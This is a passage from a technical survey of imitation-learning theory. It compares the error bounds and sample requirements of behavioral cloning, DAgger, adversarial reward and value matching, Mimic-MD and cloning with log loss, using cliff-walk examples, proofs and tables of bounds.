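All three formulas are exact, and the cliff walk confirms it. With 100 steps and a 1% chance of falling at each, the gap is about 37. In the off-policy formula, a learner that gets through the first step has an expected total of 63.4, and one that falls there gets nothing. The first step therefore contributes 0.01 × 63.4 = 0.63, and the last contributes 0.01. In the on-policy formula, the first step contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, because the expert would have finished the walk, and the last contributes less than 0.004, because the learner has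 usually fallen by then. Summed over all 100 steps, both formulas give about 37. They stop being equivalent only when a program has to minimise them without knowing the true reward or the true values.

### The proof for reward moments

Let the discriminator choose any f from a set of functions with values between 0 and 1, and suppose the true reward is in that set. (Swamy and colleagues let rewards run from −1 to 1, which changes only the constants.) The payoff of the game is the average difference per step,

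U(π,f) = (1/H) × (E_expert[Σ f(s_t,a_t)] − E_π[Σ f(s_t,a_t)]).

The discriminator maximises it and the learner minimises it. A perfect copy of the expert has a payoff of 0 whatever f is.

Training rarely ends at a perfect solution. Suppose it ends with a policy π and a function g such that neither player could improve its payoff by more than ε/2 by changing its own choice. Then

max over f of U(π,f) ≤ U(π,g) + ε/2 ≤ U(expert,g) + ε = ε.

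The first inequality holds because the discriminator could gain at most ε/2 by replacing g. The second holds because the learner could gain at most ε/2 by switching to a copy of the expert. So no permitted function separates the learner from the expert by more than ε per step, and the bound follows:

gap = E_expert[Σ r] − E_learner[Σ r]

≤ max over f of (E_expert[Σ f] − E_learner[Σ f])

= H × max over f of U(π,f)

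≤ εH.

The second line holds because r is in the discriminator's function class, the third by the definition of the payoff, and the last by the inequality above.

The discriminator compares averages over the learner's own rollouts, so the learner's occupancy already includes every consequence of its mistakes. The proof therefore doesn't need to track how an error spreads over time. The linear bound then follows by addition, because if two policies differ in average reward per step by at most ε under every candidate reward, their total rewards over H steps differ by at most εH.

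The proof relies on two assumptions, one of which is that the learner can copy the expert. If its model class is too limited, the payoff may never reach zero, and ε can't fall below the mismatch of the best policy available. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, prove a bound of this kind for an algorithm that knows the environment's dynamics. The gap is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest occupancy mismatch that any policy in the class can achieve, plus a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The unavoidable mismatch is therefore multiplied by the effective horizon only once.

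The other assumption is that the discriminator's set of functions includes the true reward. Otherwise ε can be zero while the true gap is large, as can happen when hand-picked features omit something the reward depends on. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the gap for a finite set of recordings. Suppose that, for every permitted reward, the average total reward in the recordings is within Δ of the expert's true average. The policy that best matches the recordings is at least as close to them as the expert is, so it is within Δ of them and therefore within 2Δ of the expert. An entropy bonus adds a term proportional to its weight.

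### The table of bounds

The same argument works for value moments, except that the functions have a wider range. Swamy and colleagues rescale them to a common range before measuring ε, so, up to a constant, each bound has the form

gap ≤ H × (the most that one step's term can be worth) × ε.

The reward for one step is at most 1. A learner's value can be as large as the horizon H, because one action may determine the rewards for the rest of the run. Under the expert's value function, a wrong action lowers the expected total reward by at most the recoverability μ, by definition.

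| What the method matches | Needs besides demonstrations | Most one term is worth | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Rollouts | 1 | εH | εH |
| Off-policy value moments | Nothing | H | εH² | εH² |
| On-policy value moments | Rollouts and expert queries | μ | εμH | εH |

GAIL matches reward moments, cloning and ValueDICE match off-policy value moments, and DAgger matches on-policy value moments. Swamy and colleagues describe SQIL as a version of the reward game that never updates its discriminator, which removes the guarantee. Like SQIL, their alternative, AdRIL, gives a reward of 1 for each expert step, but it penalises steps from the learner's earlier rollouts and recalculates the penalties as new rollouts come in.

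The lower bounds all use the cliff example. For reward moments, the learner falls at the first step with probability ε and otherwise makes no mistakes. On average, it spends a fraction ε of its time at the bottom. All of that time can count toward the discriminator's matching error, so the error is ε and the loss is εH. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the learner loses one step's worth of reward on average.

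The example for off-policy value moments is the learner that makes all its errors at the first step, as in the worst case for cloning. Its average error on the expert's states is ε, and it loses εH².

For on-policy value moments, Swamy and colleagues reuse the reward example, so their lower bound doesn't include μ. But μ can still matter, as it does on the cliff, where it is about H. A learner that falls at the first step with probability εH disagrees with the expert only at that step, since no action makes any difference at the bottom. Its average disagreement over its own states is therefore ε, and it loses εH², which equals the upper bound.

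This kind of lower bound means that some policy with matching error ε loses this much, but a particular algorithm may well return a better policy. For example, cloning on the open path loses only εH.

### Copying error and matching error

The meaning of ε varies between rows of the table, so comparing the rows does not show that reward matching reduces the loss by a factor of H. For cloning, ε is a copying error, the share of the expert's states in which the learner picks a different action. For reward moments, ε is a matching error, the largest per-step difference that the discriminator can detect between the learner's occupancy and the expert's.

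The cliff walker that falls with probability 0.01 at each step has a copying error of 0.01, but on average 37 of its 100 steps are in states the expert never visits. A discriminator that outputs 1 on the path and 0 elsewhere therefore averages 0.37 higher on the expert's steps than on the learner's, and this difference is the matching error. The linear bound on the loss is 0.37 × 100 = 37, which is exactly what the learner loses. The quadratic bound, 0.01 × 100² = 100, also holds for this policy.

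To get the matching error down to 0.01 on this walk, a learner could fall only about once in 5,000 steps. On a walk of 1,000 steps, it could fall only about once in 50,000. In both cases, about 98% of its walks would have to end without a fall. Keeping the matching error constant therefore requires copying errors to become rarer as the task gets longer.

Swamy and colleagues prove that errors may have to become rarer as H grows, using an example with two states, a good one and a bad one that the learner cannot leave. A learner that takes the wrong action in the good state with probability κ loses on the order of κH², as long as κH is below about 1, since the loss can never exceed H. For the loss to grow only linearly, κ has to shrink in proportion to 1/H. They conclude that neither reward matching nor querying an expert reliably achieves linear growth on such tasks.

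Reward matching does provide a training signal that includes the damage from mistakes. The cloned walker's error rate on the expert's states is only 1%, but the discriminator's score for the same policy reflects that over a third of the run has gone wrong. The RL step then trains the policy to reduce that damage. This matters most when the learner can't get every action right, because, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue, it then needs interaction to find out which mistakes do the most harm.

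The gain is much larger when recovery is possible. In the LOOP example, the expert could leave the bad state in one step, but the recordings contain no example of this. If a cloned learner has a 1% chance of entering that state at each step and then stays there, it loses 37 over 100 steps, as in the cliff example, and its matching error is 0.37. With reward matching, the discriminator gives the bad state a low score, and RL can find the action that leads out. If the learner still errs on 1% of its steps but now returns at once, the matching error drops to about 0.01 and the loss to about 1, even though its copying error on the expert's states is unchanged.

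### Which mistakes the learner must avoid

A single μ for the whole task is a crude summary, because it takes the worst action in the worst state. In his thesis, Swamy calls the earlier analysis simplistic and notes that it implicitly assumes cliff-like problems. He replaces μ with a separate cost for each state. Let K_E(s) be the most that any action in state s could cost, under any candidate reward, if the expert then took over. If the learner solves the game exactly, its gap is at most

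min over π of E_π[Σ K_E(s_t) × ‖π_E(·|s_t) − π(·|s_t)‖₁],

where the last factor measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. A walker whose route passes one short cliff needs to be very accurate beside it, and can be careless elsewhere.

This bound can still be too pessimistic. It depends on how well the expert would cope in the learner's states, and an expert may be poor in places it never visits. If the learner manages well there by itself, the expert's weakness shouldn't count against it. Swamy therefore allows comparison with any reference policy π*:

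gap ≤ min over π and π* of: max over f of [J(expert,f) − J(π*,f)] + E_π[Σ K*(s_t) × ‖π*(·|s_t) − π(·|s_t)‖₁],

where J(π,f) is the expected total of f under π, and K* is the same cost when π* takes over instead of the expert. The learner does well if some reference policy performs about as well as the expert, can recover from the learner's mistakes, and rarely disagrees with the learner in the states the learner visits.

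Suppose the expert walks along the very edge and the reference policy walks a metre inland. A stumble inland loses only one step, so an unsteady learner can follow the reference without losing much reward. But the reference must do nearly as well as the expert under every reward available to the discriminator. It does if those rewards concern only progress and falls. If they can also include being within ten centimetres of the edge, the inland route scores badly and the first term becomes large. An unrestricted discriminator would rule out every reference policy whose occupancy differs from the expert's. Leaving irrelevant details out of the discriminator can therefore help, provided the engineer knows which ones they are.

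The bound is also tight in a somewhat trivial sense, because setting π* = π makes the second term zero and turns the inequality into an equality. The bound is informative when there is a reference policy that we can analyse.

### Why recordings alone lose the guarantee

A careful expert produces the same recordings on the cliff as on the open path, because it never steps off either. A program that learns only from the recordings must therefore treat the two tasks identically. A policy that errs on 1% of steps, however, loses about 37 steps on the cliff and 1 on the open path. The program could tell the tasks apart from a single rollout that includes a fall.

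This limit survives the algebra that turns a reward-matching objective into an offline one. Swamy and colleagues' offline method, AdVIL, uses the same substitution as ValueDICE, writing f as the average drop in a function v from one step to the next. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

max over v of E_expert[Σ (v(s_t,a_t) − average of v(s_t,a) over the learner's choices)].

This is the off-policy formula with v in place of Q^learner, and it needs no rollouts. The substitution is exact, so it may seem that the linear bound should still hold.

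Because v adds up f over the rest of the run, it may need values as large as H to represent an f between 0 and 1. An error of ε on the rescaled v can therefore mean an error of εH at every step. The demonstrations can't show how large v needs to be, because they don't show what happens after an action the expert never took. A program that allows v to be large everywhere has to treat any deviation as possibly disastrous, while one that keeps v small may miss a deviation that is. An engineer who knows which deviations are disastrous can build that into the choice of v, but that knowledge doesn't come from the demonstrations.

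With continuous actions the worst case is more severe. A cloned policy almost never outputs exactly the expert's steering angle, so it is more useful to measure the size of each deviation than to count wrong actions. If the learner's own reactions enlarge a deviation by 10% per step, it is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds for this kind of imitation even when the expert and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour summarise the consequence, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon for offline methods that have no information about the dynamics and return smooth policies with the same amount of randomness in every state. They show that inverse RL avoids this if the true reward is in the discriminator's set and there are enough recordings to estimate the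 averages.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* describes two ways to prevent errors from compounding without rollouts. The first is to use demonstrations that cover enough of the surrounding states. The second is to know the dynamics exactly, which works if the expert keeps the system stable and the program searches only among policies that do the same, although this search may be impractically slow. Each remedy provides some information about what happens after the learner departs from the expert's path.

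### The price of the better bound

Reward matching has a tighter bound than DAgger and never consults the expert again, but Swamy and colleagues explain that it requires a harder search. In their example, every action leads to a new state, so the possible runs form a tree, and the expert always takes the rightmost branch. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ runs, a little over a million. A learner matching reward moments may have to search among all of them, because an early choice determines which states it can reach later. Matching values amounts to choosing between two branches at one node on each level of the tree, which makes 40 options in total.

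The linear bound assumes that this search succeeds. Starting the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations can shorten the search, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the reduction as exponential. But practice from those states doesn't guarantee that the learner can reach them. In their example, a humanoid robot can complete a backflip from the halfway point but may be unable to reach that point by itself.

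## How many demonstrations and trials the guarantees require

The linear bound multiplies the horizon H by the matching error ε, and making ε small takes a lot of data. The learner must estimate the expert's averages from a limited set of demonstrations, then use trial and error to find a policy that matches them. A method whose bound grows more slowly with H may therefore still need more data than cloning to reach the same imitation gap.

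Most exact results concern tasks with a finite number of states, S. N is the number of complete expert runs in the recordings. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, as before, and the expert is deterministic unless stated otherwise. The right action in a given state may change from step to step, so the learner needs data on what the expert does in each state at each step.

### What cloning needs

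With S possible states, cloning can copy the expert wherever the recordings show an action and guess elsewhere. If the expert is in a given state at a given step with probability p, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so that state adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the error rate. The recordings rarely miss common states, and very rare states add little error, so this bound is largest when p is about 1/N. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the total over all states by 4S/(9N). Multiplying by H², where H is the number of steps, as in the classical analysis, gives a performance gap of at most about SH²/N.

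They also prove that no other method can guarantee a better rate from recordings alone. Ross and Bagnell had shown only that some policy with error rate ε loses εH², and in their example cloning needs just one demonstration to lose nothing. The new example is a cliff with many states along the top. The expert's action leads to another random state on the top, and any other action leads permanently to the bottom. At any given step, most of the top states each come up with probability 1/(N + 1), so the chance that none of the N recordings visits a particular one of these at that step is about 37%. The learner therefore reaches an unfamiliar state with probability of order S/N per step, and if it guesses wrong there, it loses the reward for the rest of the run.

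On this task, DAgger with N runs does no better in the worst case than cloning with N demonstrations, even though the learner can ask the expert for advice. If the learner follows that advice throughout a run, it has collected one more ordinary demonstration, and if it doesn't, it falls and learns nothing more from that run.

### What occupancy matching needs

A learner that knows the dynamics exactly, as it would after unlimited rollouts, can calculate its own occupancy but still has to estimate the expert's. A simple way to do this, which GAIL also uses, is to count visits in the recordings. The error of this count is about √(S/N) per step, so the gap over the run is about H√(S/N). Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that this bound is linear in H but falls more slowly than cloning's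 as N grows. Halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for cloning's bound.

The two bounds cross where SH²/N = H√(S/N), which is at N = SH². With 20 states and 100 steps, that is 200,000 demonstrations. Ignoring constants, the bounds on either side of the crossing are:

- at 2,000 demonstrations, 100 for cloning (the whole run) and 10 for matching
- at 20,000, 10 for cloning and 3.2 for matching
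- at 200,000, 1 for both
- at 2,000,000, 0.1 for cloning and 0.32 for matching.

The two bounds cross at a value of 1 for any S and H, so cloning has the better guarantee only when the learner is within about one step's reward of the expert.

Plain matching is slow partly because it doesn't favor copying the expert's action, even in states where the recordings show what the expert did. Say the learner can't avoid being in a certain state 10% of the time, and by chance the expert is there only 8% of the time in the recordings. If the learner always copies the expert's action there, it takes that action 2 percentage points more often than in the recordings. If it copies the action only 80% of the time, the frequency of that action matches exactly, but the learner spends 2% of its time on actions the expert never took there. The total mismatch is the same in both cases, so the method rates them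 equally.

### Mimic-MD

Rajaraman and colleagues' 2020 algorithm, Mimic-MD, removes this ambiguity by combining cloning with matching.

1. Split the recordings into two halves.
2. Allow only policies that copy the expert wherever the first half shows its action.
3. In the second half, take the runs that have passed through a state the first half doesn't cover. Count how often they visit each state and action from then on.
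4. Use the known dynamics to find the allowed policy whose own frequencies in such runs are closest to those counts.

While a run stays in covered states, the learner and the expert act identically, so there is nothing to estimate. The chance that the expert has left the covered states by step t is at most about St/N. Because only the runs that have left need estimating, the counting error at that step falls from √(S/N) to √(S/N) × √(St/N) = S√t/N, and summing over the steps gives SH^(3/2)/N. In the example with 20 states and 100 steps, 20,000 demonstrations give a bound of 1, a tenth of cloning's.

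Rajaraman and colleagues explain the same gain through simulation. A learner that knows the dynamics can replay the expert's recorded actions in a simulator any number of times, which gives a much smoother estimate of the expert's occupancy than a few recordings do. It needs the real recordings only for runs that reach a state with no recorded action. Researchers later named this technique replay estimation.

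The 2021 paper also shows that a computer can solve Mimic-MD's optimisation in polynomial time, and that H^(3/2) is the best possible dependence on the horizon when there are at least three states. The proof of the horizon bound uses a junction that the expert reaches with probability of about 1/N at each step. The expert turns left or right depending on the step, and one of the two roads gives a reward for the rest of the run. The recordings miss the expert's choice at a constant fraction of the steps, and the learner can't choose the better road itself because it has no information about which one gives the reward. The unknown choices partly cancel, like coin tosses, leaving an uncertainty of order √H/N about each later step and H^(3/2)/N about the whole run. If the learner may assume that the expert's choices are optimal, a different algorithm reduces the loss on this task to about H/N,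 up to a logarithmic factor.

These results all depend on the expert being deterministic. For a stochastic expert, the best upper bound in the 2020 paper is behavioral cloning's rate times log N, even when the dynamics are known.

### When one demonstration is enough

Adversarial imitation sometimes matches an expert after a single demonstration. A bound of H√(S/N) can't explain this, because at N = 1 it exceeds the length of the run. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) explain it for tasks that resemble the cliff. In these tasks, the expert's action keeps the learner among the good states and can lead to any of them, while every other action leads to permanent failure. They prove that, with known dynamics, the gap of plain occupancy matching on such tasks is at most of order 1, regardless of the task's length, and falls as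 √(S/N) once N exceeds S.

Their two-step example shows why. A run starts in one of two good states with equal probability, and both recordings start in the first. Cloning has no data for the second state, so it picks the wrong action there half the time, fails in a quarter of runs and loses 0.5 on average. With matching, the action chosen in the second state doesn't affect the mismatch at step one, because the recordings never show that state at step one. But a wrong action puts the learner in the failure state at step two, and the recordings contain no failures. Reducing the mismatch at step two therefore pushes the learner towards the right action at step one, even though nobody demonstrated it in that state. Only the last step lacks this correction, so the gap stays near 1.

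In a simulation with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, behavioral cloning lost 998.9 of the 1,000 available points of reward, while distribution matching lost 0.7. Doubling the number of steps doubled the loss from cloning but did not change the loss from matching.

This result depends on mistakes showing up in later states. Xu and colleagues also study tasks in which every state leads only to itself, so later steps give no information about earlier ones. On these tasks, the H√(S/N) bound for plain matching is tight. Cloning loses only about SH/N, because a recording that starts in a state shows the correct action there for the whole run. This loss is smaller than H√(S/N) once N exceeds S.

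When the state is a camera image, counting visits is hopeless, so the discriminator has to generalise. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) analyse this case with discounted rewards in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. Their bound grows quadratically with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), for cloning and linearly for GAIL. With m recorded state–action pairs, the estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√m for GAIL and 1/m for cloning a deterministic expert. A simpler discriminator needs fewer pairs, but its functions may be a poor basis for building the true reward, which makes the bound larger. They note that the linear dependence on the horizon does not make GAIL better overall.

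The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The numerical column assumes S = 20, H = 100 and N = 20,000.

| Method and setting | Upper bound on the gap | Value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, unknown dynamics | SH²/N | 10 | SH²/N for any method |
| Expert queries during N runs | SH²/N | 10 | SH²/N for any method |
| Plain matching, known dynamics | H√(S/N) | 3.2 | H√(S/N) for this method |
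| Mimic-MD, known dynamics | the smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^(3/2)/N | 1 | SH/N and H^(3/2)/N for any method |
| Plain matching, known dynamics, permanent-failure tasks | the smaller of 1 and √(S/N) | 0.03 | – |
| Cloning, discounted, m pairs | (1/(1 − γ)²) × log(number of policies)/m | – | – |
| GAIL, discounted, m pairs | (1/(1 − γ)) × 1/√m, plus optimisation and model-class errors | – | – |

### The cost of searching

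A learner that knows the dynamics can simulate rollouts without interacting with the environment. In practice, a learner has to try actions to find out where they lead, and inverse RL can require far too many trials. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that on some tasks the standard algorithms need on the order of A^H interactions to get within half of the best possible total reward, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. With two actions and 100 steps, that is about 10³⁰ interactions.

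*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) again uses a tree of choices to show how much of this search can be wasted. The discriminator rewards the leaf where the expert ends up and, by mistake, one other leaf. To find the best policy under this reward, the learner has to search the whole tree for the second leaf, even though finding it doesn't help the learner imitate the expert.

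The demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, and Swamy and colleagues start the learner from those states. Their first algorithm, MMDP, trains a separate policy for each step, beginning with the last. To train the policy for step t, it places the learner in a state the expert visited at step t, tries a random action, and then follows the already trained policies until the run ends. It picks the policy for step t whose results the discriminator is least able to distinguish from the expert's. Each search therefore covers only one new decision. The number of interactions per step is at most of order H³A²/ε², times a logarithm. With H = 100, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 4 × 10¹⁰ over all steps, which is huge but far below 10³⁰.

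In exchange, MMDP gives up the linear guarantee. Its gap can reach εH², and Swamy and colleagues show that this bound is tight. Each policy trains from the expert's states, so an earlier mistake can take the learner to states where the policy may not have trained. The same applies to their second algorithm, NRMM, which trains a single policy for all steps.

MMDP can still do better than cloning, because its practice runs show what the later policies will do. Suppose a road has three lanes, the expert stays in the middle, and only the bottom lane earns no reward. The policy for step two swerves down a lane with probability 0.1, and all later policies go straight. Cloning copies the expert at step one and stays in the middle, so it loses 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 on average over 100 steps. MMDP learns to move up at step one, so a swerve only returns it to the middle lane and it loses nothing.

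A third algorithm, FILTER, mixes these resets with runs from the normal start. The resets shorten the search, while the normal starts give the learner some practice in the states it reaches by itself. All three algorithms need a simulator that can start from any recorded state, which is easy to arrange in a video game but not with a real car in the middle of a turn.

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the expert's data into the RL step instead. The learner trains on a mixture of its own rollouts and the demonstrations, which concentrates training on good states. They show that the RL step only has to find a policy that competes with the expert under the current reward, not the best policy. This weaker target is enough for the proof of the linear bound, which compares the learner's policy only with a copy of the expert. The method gives up the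 attraction of Syed and Schapire's game, the assurance of finding a policy better than the expert's when the reward allows it.

### Learning a model of the dynamics

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) bounds both the number of demonstrations and the number of rollouts required. Its algorithm, MB-AIL, learns a model of the dynamics from its rollouts. In each round, it runs the current policy, updates the reward to separate that policy from the expert, and discards every candidate model that fits the observed transitions much worse than the best one. It then chooses the policy and remaining model with the highest predicted reward. This optimistic choice leads the learner to states where the remaining models' predictions differ, so the next rollout shows which models are wrong.

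They scale total reward to at most 1, so their ε is the gap as a fraction of the maximum. The main terms in their bounds are

demonstrations: σ_E² × log R / ε²

rollouts: σ² × (d × log P + log R) / ε².

R and P measure the number of candidate rewards and models, and d measures how hard the models are to tell apart by exploring. σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward, and σ² is the largest variance among the policies the algorithm might try. The required number of rollouts also includes a term of order 1/ε² that remains even when nothing is random. Li and colleagues call the result horizon-free because H appears only inside logarithms. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the gap becomes about H × σ_E × √((log R)/N), which grows linearly with H and shrinks slowly with N, as in plain matching.

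Their lower bound for demonstrations is of order σ_E²/ε², so the upper bound is within a factor of log R of the best possible. The lower bound for rollouts, σ² × (log P)² × exp(−N)/ε², is much less informative because it shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, and the same theorem requires at least about σ²/ε² demonstrations. With σ² = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, that is around 400 demonstrations, ignoring constants, and exp(−400) is below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. Their claim that MB-AIL's use of rollouts is close to optimal therefore holds only when demonstrations are very scarce.

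They also tested a neural-network version on three simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations each. On the humanoid it scored 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885, while GAIL scored 1,614 and cloning 343. On the other two robots it scored about the same as the best earlier method. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and the network version approximates the algorithm analyzed in the proofs.

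The bounds also indicate that matching has the advantage when there are few plausible rewards but many plausible policies. With only one candidate reward, the problem is ordinary RL and needs no demonstrations. Cloning has the advantage when the expert follows a simple deterministic rule in an unpredictable world. In driving, for example, random traffic makes the expert's average results harder to estimate, so matching needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. But the traffic doesn't obscure which action the expert took in a given state, and by Foster and colleagues' analysis, cloning with log loss needs on the order of 1/ε.

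## When cloning with log loss does as well in theory

Cloning's 1/ε rate comes from a theorem by Foster and colleagues that weakens the main theoretical argument for matching. They assume a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains it, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step. The imitation gap of cloning with log loss then grows at most linearly with the horizon H, even though cloning uses no rollouts. If the total reward for a run doesn't grow with its length, the bound doesn't grow either.

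### Log loss compares whole runs

The probability of a complete run under a policy π is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log P_π(run) = Σ log π(a_t|s_t) + (terms for the starting state and the dynamics).

The terms in brackets are the same for every policy, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy produced it. The policy with the lowest summed log loss therefore gives the complete recorded runs the highest probability. Cloning with log loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over runs, and it doesn't require knowing the dynamics. A policy with the expert's distribution over runs also has the expert's occupancy, so cloning and occupancy matching have the same target.

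The distance between the two distributions over runs determines how much reward the learner can lose. The squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ over runs (√P_π(run) − √P_E(run))²,

is 0 when the learner's distribution P_π equals the expert's, P_E, and 2 when they have no run in common. With N recorded runs and |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert, the cloned policy satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N

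with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof of this bound starts from the fact that a wrong candidate can win only if the recordings are at least as probable under it as under the expert. For a single recorded run, the average of √(P_π/P_E) is 1 − D²/2. The runs are independent, so the product of these square roots over N recordings averages (1 − D²/2)^N, which is at most exp(−N D²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the product reaches 1 is also at most exp(−N D²/2). Multiplying by |Π| covers all the candidates, and setting the result equal to δ gives the bound. H doesn't appear because each recording counts as one draw, however long it is.

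### From whole runs to the imitation gap

Let p be the probability that a run by the learner contains at least one action the expert would not have taken. A deterministic expert never produces such a run, so P_E is zero for that run, and the run adds its full probability under the learner to D². Together these runs add p, so p ≤ D².

Until the first disagreement, the learner and the expert take the same actions in the same states. We can therefore pair their runs so that a fraction 1 − p are identical and earn the same reward. In the others, the learner loses at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn. So

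gap ≤ R × p ≤ R × D².

Foster and colleagues' version has a looser constant, 4R × D², which leads to gap ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

The proof avoids the extra factor of H because p is the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's. A learner that first disagrees with the expert at step 60 has followed the expert's path for 59 steps, so the recordings cover the state where it goes wrong. The bound then counts the whole run as lost at that first error, so later errors add nothing to it.

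This works even on the cliff, where mistakes have to become rarer as the walk gets longer, because longer recordings also make mistakes easier to detect. A policy that steps off the edge with probability 0.01 at each step assigns a probability of 37% to a safe 100-step walk and 0.004% to a safe 1,000-step walk, while the expert's policy assigns 100% to both. The same error rate per step therefore produces ten times as much summed log loss on the longer walk.

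### The bounds, with numbers

Let M be the number of candidate rules for choosing an action in each state. If the policy uses one rule throughout, there are M candidate policies. If each of the H steps has its own rule, there are M^H candidate policies, and the logarithm of that number is H times as large.

In the earlier example of 20 states, two actions and 20,000 demonstrations, M = 2²⁰, about a million, and log M is 13.9. The bounds in the table leave out constants, but the numbers come from Foster and colleagues' full formula with δ = 0.05.

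| Reward | Rules | Bound on the gap | H = 100 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total at most R, here 1 | Shared by all steps | R log M / N | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Total at most R, here 1 | Separate for each step | HR log M / N | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Up to 1 per step | Shared by all steps | H log M / N | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Up to 1 per step | Separate for each step | H² log M / N | 56 | 222 |

For example, the 0.70 is 8 × 100 × 17.6/20,000, where 17.6 is log(2M/0.05). The 222 exceeds the total reward available in the whole run, so that bound is uninformative.

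Nearly all neural policies share parameters across steps, including language models, which apply the same weights at every position in a text. When a task gives a single reward for success or failure, R = 1 no matter how many steps it takes. The top row is therefore relevant to many current applications.

The theorem explains how the gap grows with H much better than it predicts how many demonstrations a network needs. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32,000,000) policies, so log M can be as large as 22 million. By this count, it would take over 22 million demonstrations to rule out even a policy that shares no runs with the expert's. In practice, networks learn from far fewer. M may also have to grow with H if a longer task needs a more complex policy. Foster and colleagues suggest this is why performance fell with length in their bracket-completion experiment.

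### Why the quadratic lower bounds are still true

The classical argument first shows that cloning's average error rate can be about 1/N, then that a policy with average error rate ε can lose εH². Foster and colleagues note that each result is tight on some task. But multiplying the two worst cases overstates the loss when the learner uses the same rule at every time step.

Suppose there are 1,000 recordings of a 100-step task with rewards of up to 1 per step. In one task, one run in 1,000 starts on an unusual road that the recordings miss, and the learner makes an error at every step of that run. Its average error rate per step is 0.001, and it loses an average of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 per run. In another task, one run in 1,000 reaches a difficult spot on a cliff, where the learner makes a single error and falls. It also loses at most 0.1 on average, but its average error rate is only 0.00001.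 The classical calculation combines the error rate from the unusual road with the loss per error from the cliff, and gets 0.001 × 100² = 10.

A policy that loses 10 on the cliff has to fall early in about one run in ten. The chance that none of 1,000 recordings includes a place where it goes wrong is 0.9^1000, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Ross and Bagnell were right that a policy with this error rate can lose this much, but cloning on 1,000 recordings is extremely unlikely to produce it.

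The same argument works without log loss if every candidate policy is deterministic and the learner reproduces every recorded action. Much of the improvement therefore comes from analysing whole runs. In practice, log loss is much easier to minimise than a count of mistakes, and it works for policies that choose actions at random.

Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound of SH²/N, by contrast, applies to every method that uses only recordings. Their learner needs a separate rule for each step, which puts it in the bottom row of the table, where quadratic growth does occur. With a shared rule, seeing the expert's action in a state at one step is enough to know what to do in that state at every other step.

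How much expert queries help also depends on whether the steps share a rule. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order μH log M/N, up to a logarithmic factor, for a version of DAgger that uses log loss, and it holds in both cases. When μ is small, this is a large improvement on cloning's H² log M/N bound for separate rules, but it improves on the H log M/N bound for a shared rule only if μ is well below 1.

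They also prove that with shared rules no method can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than H/N, even if it can query the expert, the dynamics are known and any mistake can be corrected with a loss of 1 in reward. Their example needs only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. The unusual road shows how this can happen. A simulator can put the learner on that road any number of times, but if the recordings don't include the road, they contain no evidence of what the expert would do there, and matching them more closely doesn't supply it.

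Interaction can still help on particular tasks. In another example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and its second action is a simple correction. A method that uses only recordings has to learn the complicated pattern, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to log|Π|. DAgger can ignore the pattern and learn the correction from a few queries. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it has only two steps, so it shows that interaction can have a benefit unrelated to the horizon.

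### Random and noisy experts

The proof for deterministic experts doesn't extend to experts that choose at random, because even two copies of such an expert will disagree. Foster and colleagues' bound for this case is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

gap ≤ σ√(log|Π|/N) + R log|Π|/N.

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. It is the sum, over the steps of a run, of the squared difference between the value of the chosen action and the average value over the expert's choices. It is never more than the variance of the total reward, which is at most R², so if R is 1, the bound still doesn't depend on H.

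With rewards at every step, σ can be as large as H. Reducing the gap to one step's reward then takes about H² log|Π| demonstrations, or 10,000 × log|Π| for a 100-step task, compared with 100 × log|Π| for a deterministic expert. Foster and colleagues prove that this quadratic requirement is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert. If no single action changes the expected reward by more than about 1 in either direction, σ² is at most about H, and the requirement drops to the order of H log|Π|.

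An expert's mistakes are a more serious problem if the learner is supposed to avoid copying them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that training a student language model on a teacher's feedback about the student's own output often beats SFT, even when both models have the same architecture. In that case the student can represent the teacher's policy, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the difference.

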